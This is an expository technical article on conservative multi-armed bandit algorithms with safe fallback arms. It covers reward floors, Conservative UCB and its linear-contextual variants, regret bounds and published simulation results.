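# Safe fallback arms in online model selection

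## What a safe arm is and how its protection is measured

Online model selection is the task of choosing among several models, policies or learning algorithms while they are in use, based on their results. A safe fallback arm is a trusted option that stays available during the search and limits the losses from trying the others. The usual setting is a company that already has something that works, such as a website front page that engineers have tuned for years. The manager suspects that another layout would earn more clicks but can only find out by showing other layouts to visitors, and a bad layout loses clicks for as long as it stays up. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) give the example of a company whose revenue cannot fall more than 10% below its current level at any point in time. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues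 (2026) study a more recent case, in which the operator of an application pays a dependable provider to run a language model and would like to move traffic to cheaper hosts of the same model.

### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

The mathematical model behind such searches is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike and pay differently. In the basic version, as Slivkins (2019) sets it out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a learner has K options, called arms, and plays T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Every arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), which the learner does not know, and each play yields an independent draw from that arm's distribution. For the website, an arm is a page, a round is a visitor, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The learner sees the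 reward of the arm it played and learns nothing about what the others would have paid. This is bandit feedback, and it is why exploration costs something. (An adversarial version of the problem drops the fixed means and allows any sequence of rewards, as though an opponent chose them.)

Regret is the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. If μ⋆ is the highest mean and aₜ is the arm played in round t, then

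R(T) = μ⋆·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

A learner that settles on a suboptimal arm loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Good learners have regret that grows like √T or log T, so their average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Replacing μ⋆ with the safe arm's mean μ₀ in the same formula gives the baseline regret, which is the reward lost compared with always playing the safe arm. Baseline regret is negative if the search succeeds, because the learner then earns more than the safe arm would have.

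The learner judges arms only by their average rewards, so it needs to know how accurate those averages are. Slivkins shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's average stays within r = √(2 log T / n) of its true mean in all T rounds, where n is the number of times that arm has been played. The average plus r is the arm's upper confidence bound, and the average minus r is its lower confidence bound. With T = 10,000, r is about 0.43 after 100 plays and 0.14 after 1,000, so it takes many visitors to distinguish two pages whose click rates differ by a few percentage points.

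Under the UCB ("upper confidence bound") rule, the learner plays the arm with the highest upper bound in each round. An arm's upper bound is high either because its rewards have been high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to play it. The rule also limits how often the learner plays bad arms. If the bounds hold and the learner picks an arm whose mean is Δ below the best, then that arm's upper bound was at least μ⋆, so Δ is at most 2r, and the arm has been played at most about 8 log T / Δ² times. Summing over the arms gives regret of order √(KT log T). The same bounds can also be used for eviction, which means removing an arm from the set that the learner may play. The successive elimination algorithm drops an arm once its upper bound falls below some other arm's lower bound.

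None of this limits the loss in the early rounds. Suppose the current page has a mean of 0.5 and each of ten alternatives has a mean of 0.1. Early on, every page has a short history and a wide interval, so the UCB rule spreads its plays across all of them. With T = 10,000, and with averages close to the true means, it shows the current page about 16 times in the first 100 rounds and each alternative eight or nine times. This yields about 16 clicks, compared with 50 from showing only the current page. Over 10,000 rounds the average loss per round becomes small, but a company that depends on this week's revenue may fail before then.

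### When the options are themselves learners

In model selection, an arm may be a whole learning algorithm. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) describes a protocol in which a meta-learner has M base learners. In each round, the meta-learner picks one base learner, plays the action it recommends, observes the reward, and passes the action and reward back to that base learner. The meta-learner does not observe what the other base learners' actions would have earned.

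One base learner for the website might ignore who the visitor is, while another tailors the page to the visitor's location and device. Or all the base learners might run the UCB rule with confidence intervals of different widths. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) note in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* that intervals narrower than the theory prescribes often do better in practice, but overly narrow ones can make regret grow linearly.

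An ordinary arm's mean reward is fixed, while a base learner may improve or get stuck as it runs. In the setting of *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2024), a base learner's internal state changes only in rounds when the meta-learner picks it, so a slow starter may be picked too rarely to improve. The paper's plots also show that results vary widely across repeated runs of one learner on the same problem, because a learner that explores too little either finds the best action early or sticks to a poor one. Past reward is therefore a weaker guide to a base learner's future reward than to an ordinary arm's. Every round spent on a failing learner also adds its full regret to the meta-learner's total, which is the sum of its base learners' regrets.

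### What a guarantee can protect

"Limits the loss" can mean several things, and the differences are large.

The manager's condition is a floor on total reward at every time. Wu and colleagues write it as

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every t up to T,

where α is the fraction of the safe arm's reward that the learner may give up. The reward collected so far above the floor is the budget, and their algorithm explores only when the budget can pay for it. The condition holds with high probability over the whole run, or, in a weaker variant, on average over runs. It helps to know μ₀ in advance, which is reasonable for a page with years of traffic behind it; *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) makes the same assumption about a company's existing strategy, its "baseline policy".

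Constant baseline regret is a stricter requirement in the long run, because the permitted shortfall against the safe arm does not grow with T. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner with bandit feedback can keep its expected baseline regret at or below 1, even against adversarial rewards, while its regret to the best option stays of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires the baseline to be a random mix that gives every action some minimum probability, so that following the baseline also provides information about the alternatives.

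A single fixed page is unsuitable as the safe arm because constant worst-case regret to it forces worst-case regret linear in T to some other page. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that a learner whose worst-case regret to one arm is B must have worst-case regret of order TK/B to some other arm. Showing the current page teaches the learner nothing about the others, and a constant limit on regret allows too few trials of them to detect one that is slightly better. Shrinking α does not avoid this. When α is of order 1/T, the floor on total reward allows only a constant loss from exploration, and Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard".

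Some later work accepts a slightly weaker guarantee than constant baseline regret. In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) allow baseline regret to grow like (log T)², in a setting where the learner sees the losses of all options after each round.

The third requirement applies to each round separately. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) require the expected reward of every action to be at least 1 − α times that of the baseline's action in the same round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same condition. Clinical trials are the natural motivation, because a good average over all patients doesn't help a patient who received a poor therapy.

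The table gives the largest shortfall that each guarantee permits by the end of a run of T = 10,000 rounds, with α = 0.1 and a safe arm with a mean of 0.5. Always playing the safe arm earns 5,000 in expectation. For constant baseline regret, the table uses the bound of 1 from Müller and colleagues; in that case, the safe "arm" is a mix of pages with a mean of 0.5.

| Guarantee | Run of 100 rounds | Run of 10,000 | Run of 1,000,000 | Largest expected loss in one round |
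|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on total reward at every time | 5 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.5, once the budget covers it |
| Constant baseline regret | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Floor in every round | 5 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

A learner that meets the floor in every round, here an expected reward of at least 0.45, also meets the floor on total reward. The reverse is not true, because a learner with a large budget can show a page that nobody clicks and still meet the floor on total reward. Constant baseline regret is far stricter than either floor over a long run but looser at the start, because the floor on total reward permits a total shortfall of only 0.05 times the number of rounds so far, which does not reach 1 until round 20.

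Requiring the expected reward to stay above the floor in every round nearly rules out exploration when the pages are unrelated. A page with no history might have a mean of 0, so the learner cannot know that it clears 0.45. Moradipari and colleagues can still explore because the reward in their problem is a linear function of an action's known features, so the learner can use small departures from the baseline action to learn about larger ones. A website could also send each visitor to an untested page with probability 0.1. The expected reward before the draw is then at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whatever the new page is like. But this guarantee holds only on average across visitors, and the one in ten who land on the new page may have an expected reward below the floor.

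An expected loss similarly hides differences between runs. A scheme that loses 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the rest has an expected loss of 1. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, a second paper by Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), contrasts its own baseline protection, which holds in expectation at each horizon fixed in advance, with the kind of floor Wu and colleagues use, which can hold with high probability at all times simultaneously. The second guarantee is more useful to a company that gets only one run.

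Some model-selection schemes do not designate a safe arm in advance. In the 2020 scheme of Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, each base learner comes with a candidate regret bound, a curve that its regret is not supposed to exceed. A base learner is well-specified if its bound holds and misspecified otherwise. The meta-learner does not know which learners are well-specified, but it removes any that the data show to be breaking their bounds. The scheme guarantees that total regret stays within some factor of the smallest bound among the well-specified learners, provided there is at least one.

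Suppose there are five base learners, all well-specified, and the best has a regret bound of 2√T, or 200 after 10,000 rounds. Keeping the five bounds equal then limits total regret to about 1,000, though misspecified learners would increase it. This regret is measured against the best policy, which may not be the current page. If the current page were the best policy, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of 1,000 against it, twice what the 10% floor allows.

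### Available, played, and close in reward

Having a safe arm available does not by itself keep losses small. Under the plain UCB rule, the learner in the earlier example could choose the current page in every round, but it earned only a third of what that page would have brought in. Wu and colleagues saw a milder case when they simulated Unbalanced MOSS, a learner from Lattimore's paper that favors a chosen arm. The simulation had a default arm of mean 0.5, one better arm and three worse ones. The learner's regret was low, but it explored too much in the early rounds and fell below the floor.

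How often a learner plays the safe arm does not determine whether the arm stays available or whether total reward meets the floor. A learner that shows the current page to 85 of 100 visitors, and a page that nobody clicks to the other 15, earns 42.5 clicks on average, below the floor of 45. Conversely, the algorithms of Moradipari and colleagues meet the floor in every round (with high probability) but play the baseline only about log T times. Once the learner has good evidence that another action meets the floor, it rarely needs the safe one.

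Always playing the safe arm protects a learner but can leave it with high regret. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) compares learners over 10,000 rounds, with feedback in the form of preferences between items. The learner that always chose the baseline item was safe, but its regret was 3.5 times that of the conservative learner, which also kept to its constraint. The conservative learner's regret was 1.39 times that of its unconstrained counterpart. At least in that test, most of the regret that the always-baseline learner added over the unconstrained one was not needed to meet the constraint.

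"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) uses the phrase "safety w.r.t. a baseline", which means earning a reward close to that of a trusted option. Moradipari and colleagues call an action safe when its expected reward meets the reward floor, and they treat limits on some other quantity, with its own unknown parameter and its own feedback, as a separate variant. A new page can therefore get as many clicks as the old one and mislead its readers, and a therapy can match the standard treatment on recovery but do worse on a side effect that the reward doesn't include. If the trusted option is itself harmful, a learner that stays close to it in reward may continue the same harm.

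## Conservative UCB: explore only when past reward can pay for it

Plain UCB fails the website manager because it never checks how much reward it has already lost by exploring. In each round, Conservative UCB, which Wu and colleagues designed for this problem, finds the arm UCB would play and checks whether the reward collected so far would cover the loss if that arm did badly. If it would not, the learner plays the default arm (their name for the safe arm) and builds up reward for later exploration.

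### The budget test

Call the default arm 0 and the alternatives 1 to K, so that K no longer counts the safe arm. In symbols, the budget after t rounds is

Z = μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) − (1 − α)·μ₀·t.

The floor holds as long as Z is never negative. A default play always raises the budget by αμ₀, and a play of any arm with a mean below (1 − α)μ₀ lowers it. The learner cannot compute Z, because it does not know the alternatives' means, so it works with a lower confidence bound on Z instead. Suppose for now that it knows μ₀. In round t it does the following:

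1. For each alternative i, with Nᵢ plays so far, it computes the width √(ψ(Nᵢ)/Nᵢ). This gives the arm's upper bound Uᵢ and its lower bound λᵢ, which the learner raises to 0 if it comes out negative. An arm without any plays has an infinite upper bound and a lower bound of 0. Both bounds of the default arm are μ₀.
2. It finds the arm J with the highest upper bound, which is the arm UCB would play.
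3. It computes a lower bound on the budget that would result from playing J now: ξ = N₀μ₀ + N₁λ₁ + … + N_Kλ_K + λ_J − (1 − α)·μ₀·t.
4. If ξ is at least 0, it plays J. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

The function ψ sets the width of the intervals. The simple choice is ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ), which ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true means in every round. When they do, the true budget after playing J is at least ξ. A default play can only raise the budget, so total expected reward never falls below the floor.

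Step 3 values past plays at the current lower bounds. As the learner collects more data on an arm and its lower bound rises, every earlier play of that arm also counts for more, so the learner can use reward it had not counted before to support further exploration.

### What a trial costs

In the earlier example, μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and the floor is 0.45 per round. Each default play adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried page might have a mean of 0, so the test subtracts the full 0.45 for showing it. The budget reaches 0.45 after nine default plays, so Conservative UCB first shows an untried page in round 10.

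With K = 4 and δ = 1/10,000, the confidence interval after one play of a new page extends 4.6 on either side of the observed reward, although every mean lies between 0 and 1. The page's lower bound therefore stays at 0, and the learner needs nine more default plays before the next trial. At this stage, Conservative UCB is no faster than an ordinary A/B test that sends 10% of visitors to new pages. Wu and colleagues object that such a test may take too long when two pages perform similarly, and that stopping it early may waste the improvement. Conservative UCB can speed up once the alternatives' lower bounds rise above 0.

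A page can need hundreds of plays before its lower bound is positive. Suppose its average reward is exactly 0.4. The bound is positive once 0.4 exceeds the width, or equivalently once 0.16·N exceeds ψ(N). After 352 plays the two sides are 56.32 and 56.38, and after 353 they are 56.48 and 56.39. So the page earns no credit until its 353rd play, and if no other page has earned any by then, the learner has needed 3,177 default plays to offset this page's plays alone. Wu and colleagues also give a sharper formula for ψ, which grows with log log s instead of log s and reduces the 353 plays to 109.

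| Average reward of the page | Formula for ψ | Plays until the lower bound exceeds 0 | Plays until the lower bound reaches 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | simple | 353 | never |
| 0.4 | sharper | 109 | never |
| 0.6 | simple | 142 | 3,085 |
| 0.6 | sharper | 48 | 788 |

A page with a lower bound of 0.45 pays for itself, and above that it helps to pay for trials of other pages. (Both formulas allow for noisier rewards than clicks. For rewards between 0 and 1, half the width is enough, which cuts these numbers to roughly a quarter.)

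The test is much stricter than the floor itself. A page with a true mean of 0.4 falls only 0.05 short of the floor each time, so one default play would offset one trial if the learner knew the mean. The learner makes nine instead because it has to allow for a mean of 0. To show the effect of not knowing the mean, *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* plots the regret of Conservative UCB beside that of an oracle version that can evaluate the floor exactly.

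### How much regret the floor adds

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the floor in every round and has regret of order

√(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L = ψ(T).

The first term is the regret UCB would incur with no floor. The floor adds the second term, which grows with T only through the logarithms in L.

The proof bounds the number of default plays by looking at the last round in which the learner plays the default arm. The test has just failed in that round, so the surplus from default plays, αμ₀N₀, is smaller than the total shortfall the test assigns to the alternatives, to within one round's floor. Each alternative contributes Nᵢ·((1 − α)μ₀ − λᵢ) to that total, and this contribution is bounded.

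If the arm's mean is below the floor, UCB mostly stops playing it after about 4L/Δ² plays, where Δ is its gap to the best arm, and the charge stops growing. If the mean is above the floor, the arm's true surplus grows in proportion to the number of plays, while the allowance for uncertainty grows only with the square root of that number, so the charge rises to a peak and then falls. Under the sharper formula, the charge for a page that averages 0.6 peaks at about 29 after roughly 200 plays. About 580 plays of the default are enough to cover that peak, and the charge reaches zero after 788 plays of the page.

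The exact penalty also depends on Δ₀, the gap between the default arm and the best arm. Its main part is

(6L/(αμ₀)) × the sum over alternatives of Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

A strict floor adds little regret if the default is nearly the best arm and the others are clearly worse. UCB then drops the bad arms quickly, and each play of the default adds only a little regret.

The bound is of little use for predicting regret in runs of ordinary length. For example, suppose the default has a mean of 0.5, one alternative has a mean of 0.6 and three have means of 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 6,500, even with the sharper formula, but no learner's regret can exceed 2,000 on this problem. Always playing the default has a regret of 0.1 per round, and the bound improves on that only after about 66,000 rounds.

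### Saving first and exploring later

A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the default arm until the budget covers the worst regret that UCB could incur over the whole run, and then run UCB without any test. If that worst-case regret is R, the first phase takes about R/(αμ₀) rounds, each of which may incur constant regret. The floor thus multiplies the regret by up to 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. With four alternatives, δ = 1/10,000 and the leading constant in UCB's bound set to 1, R is about 680 for a run of 10,000 rounds. The learner would have to play the default arm for about 13,500 rounds, which is longer than the run.

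Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, trace this multiplication to a loose estimate of how much the learner must save. Suppose UCB's regret after m rounds of exploration is at most C√m. The floor lies below the best arm's mean by Δ₀ + αμ₀ per round, so the learner's shortfall against the floor is at most

C√m − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)·m.

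This peaks early and then declines, and the peak does not depend on the length of the run, so the algorithm does not need to save enough reward to cover the regret of all T rounds. In Yang and colleagues' version, the saving phase lasts C²/(αμ₀·(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) rounds. For a run of a million rounds with Δ₀ = 0.1 and constants again set to 1, that is about 6,300 default plays, compared with 138,000 under the original rule.

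However, the learner has to know Δ₀, and a company still searching for a better page does not know how much better the best one is. It could safely assume Δ₀ = 0, but the saving phase would then grow to about 19,000 rounds. Conservative UCB does not require Δ₀. Yang and colleagues also analyze a scheme of the same type that uses lower confidence bounds on the budget. Without knowing Δ₀, they obtain a penalty of order KΔ₀/(αμ₀·(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), up to logarithmic factors.

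### Why some price is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues prove that, for any learner that meets the floor, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5·αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2, provided μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1. Conservative UCB's regret has the same order as this lower bound, up to logarithmic factors.

When the floor is strict, the argument is roughly as follows. Suppose every alternative is worse than the default by a small amount Δ, except that one may be better by Δ. The learner needs about 1/(4Δ²) plays of an arm to tell whether it is better or worse. If all K alternatives are worse, testing them loses about K/(4Δ) reward in total, while the floor permits a total loss of αμ₀T. At Δ = K/(4αμ₀T), the tests would use up the whole allowance. A learner that cannot run them all without breaking the floor may miss the better arm, forgoing Δ per round, or K/(4αμ₀)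 over T rounds.

The upper and lower bounds match only in how they scale. For K = 4, T = 10,000 and the 10% floor, the two terms of the lower bound are 1.6 and 28, far below the upper bound. The term that involves the floor is the larger of the two only when α is below about 0.6%. Yang and colleagues refine this term by a factor of Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀), so the unavoidable regret from the floor also shrinks when the default is nearly the best arm.

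The proof uses only the total reward at the end of the run, so a company that checked its revenue only after the last round would face the same worst-case order of regret as one that checked it every day. On an ordinary problem, the daily check can still increase regret because it rules out early exploration.

### An unknown default mean and other variants

If the learner does not know μ₀, it keeps a confidence interval for the default arm as well. The default's mean affects both the reward from default plays and the floor, contributing (N₀ − (1 − α)t)·μ₀ to the budget. When the coefficient N₀ − (1 − α)t is negative, a higher μ₀ makes the budget smaller, so the learner uses the upper bound U₀ to be cautious. When the coefficient is zero or positive, the default plays meet the floor by themselves, whatever μ₀ is. In the example, N₀ = 9 and t = 10 make the coefficient exactly zero, so the first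 trial still comes in round 10. Until an alternative adds to the budget, the learner makes nine default plays per trial, whether or not it knows μ₀. The regret bound changes only slightly, with the 6 in the penalty becoming a 7.

When the test fails, the learner could play the arm with the highest lower bound instead of the default. If the intervals hold, this adds at least as much to the budget as playing the default would, and incurs no more regret. Wu and colleagues recommend it in practice, though they argue that it improves regret by a constant factor at most. For a floor that only has to hold on average over runs, they set δ = 1/T and tighten α slightly, from 0.1 to 0.0999 in a run of 10,000 rounds.

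Conservative UCB may change its choice after every visitor, and many companies' systems cannot update that often. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) achieve near-optimal regret under a similar floor with only a logarithmic number of policy updates. Their method uses a fixed mix of arms that explores as evenly as the floor permits. Suppose the current policy shows three pages with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the floor is 80% of its reward. The common practice of blending in uniform random choices can even these out only to 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48 without breaking the floor. Zhu and Kveton keep 80% of each original probability and give the remainder to the least-shown pages, which yields 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Both mixes guarantee the same floor, but theirs shows the first page to 27% more visitors.

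### Counting the rewards actually received

The adversarial version has no fixed means for confidence intervals, so Wu and colleagues test the rewards actually received, assuming that the default arm always gives a reward of μ₀. The learner follows any standard adversarial bandit algorithm as long as its past rewards add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t, which meets the floor even if the next reward is 0. Otherwise it plays the default. The floor then holds with certainty, but the regret penalty is of order 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), or 400 instead of 20 in the example (before the other factors). The penalty comes from the time it takes for an allowed loss of αμ₀ per round to exceed regret that grows like √t. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the problem is really harder or whether a better algorithm or analysis would reduce the penalty.

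The same test also works when rewards have fixed means, and it then needs fewer default plays than Conservative UCB. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) combines the test with UCB and proves that the expected regret from default plays stays below a constant that does not depend on T. For example, Conservative UCB counts early plays of the page with a mean of 0.4 as zero, while the test on received rewards credits each with 0.4 on average. After the first trial, about one default play per trial is therefore enough.

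Du and colleagues ran simulations with 24 to 144 alternatives, whose mean rewards were evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2, and a default with a reward of 0.7. Their algorithm had much lower regret than Conservative UCB, and both performed about as well as the default or better in the early rounds.

This certainty, however, requires a default arm whose reward is known or never falls below a known positive amount. A web page that gets either a click or nothing does not qualify, because its reward can be zero. After a lucky streak, a floor on received rewards also allows plays that leave total *expected* reward below the floor, which Conservative UCB rules out with high probability.

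### What the simulations found

Wu and colleagues simulated the five-arm problem used above, with a default of mean 0.5, one arm at 0.6 and three at 0.4. Each plotted point averages about 4,000 runs. In one experiment they fixed T at 10,000 and varied α from 0 to 1, and Conservative UCB's regret rose as the floor became stricter. In the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied T. Conservative UCB became nearly as good as UCB as T grew, and not knowing μ₀ made a relatively small difference.

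Wu and colleagues also ran Unbalanced MOSS, the algorithm from Lattimore's paper. The user sets a target Bᵢ for the regret relative to each arm i. The algorithm subtracts Bᵢ/T from each arm's upper bound and plays the arm with the highest result, so it favors arms with smaller targets. With their chosen targets, at T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, it subtracts 0.028 from each alternative and 0.014 from the default. After ten plays of each arm, the confidence widths are still around 1.5, so these subtractions hardly limit early exploration. Unbalanced MOSS constrains only the final total regret, which explains both its low regret and its early breaches of the floor.

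The test problem is mild, because a learner that divided its plays evenly among the five arms would earn 0.46 per round, just above the 10% floor of 0.45. The floor therefore rules out little except an unlucky order of play at the start, and Conservative UCB gives up most of the reward it loses at that level because it is not told that the alternatives are harmless. The published plots show average regret, so they do not show how often or how far any learner fell below the floor.

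*Conservative Dueling Bandits* reports another test in which the unconstrained learner started at 86% of the baseline's total on average and stayed below the floor for about 190 rounds. The conservative learner never dropped below 101% of the baseline's total, so it never used the slack the floor allowed, and its regret was 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's.

### When the learner cannot play the baseline

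All these schemes recover from bad trials by playing the default arm. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, remove that option. Their learner knows the baseline's mean μ₀ but can play only the K candidates. It has at most T plays to identify the best one, and it starts with an allowance B for its realized baseline regret:

(μ₀ − r₁) + … + (μ₀ − rₜ) ≤ B after every play t,

where rₜ is the reward received in round t. Rewards above μ₀ refill the allowance, and nothing else does. A learner that draws mostly poor candidates runs out and has to stop.

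Sequential Halving with Proportional Regret Rationing works in phases. In each phase, the learner plays the remaining candidates in turn until it has used up the phase's share of plays or regret. It then drops the half with the lower averages and carries any unused allowance into the next phase. The method gives early phases more of the allowance because they still contain the worst candidates, so a play there adds the most regret. A phase with m candidates gets a share proportional to m raised to a power c between 0 and 1. With eight candidates and an allowance of 100, c = 0 gives each of the three phases 33, while c = 1 gives them 57, 29 and 14.

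Nouli and colleagues prove that the surviving candidates improve at a controlled rate in a variant that judges them only on data from the current phase. They compared the method with three others on four artificial problems, with 500 runs each. On one problem, c = 0.9 found the best arm in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for an equal split of the allowance. The other two methods found it in 46% and 3%, but they were not designed for a regret limit, and Nouli and colleagues stopped them when the allowance ran out. Front-loading did not help on a problem where one arm stood out and the rest were equally bad. On that problem, another method found the best arm in nearly every run, while the new method did so in about 90%.

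Another experiment used votes from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contests, which had 3,000 to 6,000 captions each. Each candidate is a caption, and the reward is whether a voter found it funny. In one contest, the best setting, c = 0.5, picked the top caption in 53% of runs, and shifting more of the allowance to the early phases made the result worse.

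## Baseline policies when rewards depend on context

Conservative UCB uses a single fixed page as its default arm and treats the alternatives as unrelated, so it learns nothing about one page from visits to another. Real systems rarely fit these assumptions. A company's recommender shows different things to different people, and two pages with the same headline probably have similar click rates. Conservative Linear UCB (CLUCB), the algorithm in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, keeps the budget test but replaces the fixed page with a baseline policy, a rule that picks an action for each visitor. CLUCB also uses data on one action to learn about the others.

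### One set of weights for every action

In the linear model, each action comes with a list φ of d known numbers, its features, which may depend on the visitor. The action's expected reward is the weighted sum

⟨θ⋆, φ⟩ = θ⋆₁φ₁ + … + θ⋆_dφ_d.

The weights θ⋆ are the same for all actions and rounds, and the learner does not know them. In the website example, one feature might record whether a page has a video, and another whether the page has a video and the visitor is on a phone. A click on any page with a video is then evidence about every other page with a video.

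The learner estimates the weights by regularized least squares and puts a confidence set around the estimate θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains θ⋆ in every round. It is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that past actions have covered and wide in the others. For any list of features x, the rewards that the set allows lie in the range

⟨θ̂, x⟩ ± β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The matrix V accumulates the features of past actions, and β grows slowly, like √(d log t). The term after the ± is the width of x. The width of a sum is at most the sum of the widths, and often much less, because an error in θ̂ that raises one action's estimated reward may lower another's.

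In each round, CLUCB does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest upper bound, which ordinary linear UCB would play.
2. It adds this candidate's features to those of all its past exploratory actions and computes a lower bound on the reward of the total.
3. It adds the known rewards of the baseline's actions from the rounds in which it fell back.
4. If the result is at least 1 − α times what the baseline policy would have earned over all rounds so far, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline's action for this visitor.

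Step 2 applies a single set of weights to the whole history. Suppose two past actions had features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the two weights have independent errors with a width of 0.1 each. Each action's estimated reward then has a width of 0.14, so separate lower bounds would subtract 0.28 from the total. The features of the total are (2, 0), so a single lower bound on the total subtracts only 0.2.

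CLUCB assumes that the company knows the baseline's expected reward in each round, which is a weaker assumption than knowing θ⋆. The company's logs cover only actions that the baseline takes, so they may determine θ⋆ in only a few directions.

### Separate costs for learning and for caution

With probability at least 1 − δ, CLUCB meets the floor on total reward at all times, and its regret is of order

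d·√T·log T + Δ_h·n.

The first term is the regret of ordinary linear UCB. In the second, Δ_h is the largest gap in any round between the best action and the baseline's action, and n is a limit on the number of fallback rounds. Up to squared logarithms and a factor for the noise, n is

d² / (αr·(αr + Δ_l)),

where r is the baseline's lowest expected reward in any round and Δ_l is its smallest gap. Neither the formula nor the logarithms in it contain T, so the cost of caution stays constant however long the run. In the bound for Conservative UCB, it grows logarithmically.

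The proof again looks at the last round in which the learner fell back. If it had made m exploratory plays by then, the failed test implies that αr·n was smaller than roughly

C·√m·log m − (αr + Δ_l)·m,

with C proportional to d. The first part is the accumulated uncertainty about the exploratory plays, and the second is the surplus that optimistic choices bring in. Like the shortfall in Yang and colleagues' saving rule, this expression has a maximum that does not depend on T.

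Even a constant limit on fallback rounds can be very large. Suppose there are four features, rewards are clicks, the weight and feature vectors have length at most 1, δ = 0.001, the floor is 10%, and the baseline always earns 0.5, which is always 0.1 less than the best action. With the constants in the proof and a regularization parameter of 1, the limit is about 70 million rounds.

The simulated runs were far shorter than that, at 40,000 rounds. They used 100 actions with four random features each, and the tenth-best action was the baseline. CLUCB played only the baseline at first, for longer when α was smaller, and its average regret per round then approached that of linear UCB. In the first 1,000 rounds, linear UCB fell below the floor in a significant share of rounds, especially for small α, while CLUCB never did.

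### A tighter test and a wider choice of actions

The oracle experiment in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* suggested that loose estimates, rather than the floor, cause most of the extra regret. The paper therefore changes two parts of CLUCB.

CLUCB estimates the total reward of its past exploratory plays from θ̂ and subtracts a width that grows like √(d·m) after m plays. One change in the new test is that it adds up the rewards the learner received and subtracts an allowance for noise, which grows like √m. With 100 features, this deduction is about ten times smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The learner still needs the confidence set to bound the reward of the action it is about to play. Du and colleagues' test also uses received rewards but makes no deduction for noise. With the deduction, the floor still applies to expected reward.

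The new algorithm also changes what happens when the top candidate fails the test. CLUCB plays the baseline at once, even though another action may pass. The new algorithm instead plays the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass, and chooses the baseline only if none of them has an upper bound above the baseline's reward. Suppose the budget is 0.05, the floor is 0.45 per round, and the top candidate is a page with a lower bound of 0. That page fails because it could fall 0.45 short of the floor, which exceeds the budget. A second page with a lower bound of 0.42 and an upper bound of 0.9 passes because it would use up at most 0.03 of the budget.

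The changes leave the order of the regret bound the same, so the evidence that they help comes from experiments. In one test with ten unrelated arms, a million rounds and α = 0.05, the tighter valuation alone cut Conservative UCB's regret by 43%, the wider choice alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Of 70 random problems, this was the one where the combined algorithm had the smallest advantage. In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, selected the same way, the wider choice accounted for nearly all of the improvement, reducing CLUCB's regret by 38% and matching an oracle that could evaluate the floor exactly.

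A third test used ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people. The learner had to find out what a new user liked while staying within 1% of the tenth-best joke. Its regret, averaged over 100 users, was less than half of CLUCB's.

The same paper also relaxes the floor for a manager who checks results only every few days. The learner may drop below the floor between checks, as long as switching to the baseline would restore it by the next one. With a baseline reward of 0.5, a floor 10% below the baseline and a check every 1,000 rounds, the learner could begin with 100 plays of untested pages, because even if they earned nothing, 900 baseline plays would bring in the required 450. When the checks are far enough apart, the regret bound no longer includes the extra regret from meeting the floor. If a check can come at any time, the learner must again meet the floor in every round.

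### Rewards that are not linear

CLUCB's guarantee depends on the linear model being well-specified. If it is not, the confidence set may exclude the truth, making the lower bounds unreliable. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces the linear model with any online regression method, such as a neural network, whose total squared error exceeds that of the best function in its class by at most a known amount, Reg(T). The class must still contain the true function, but it can be much richer than a linear one.

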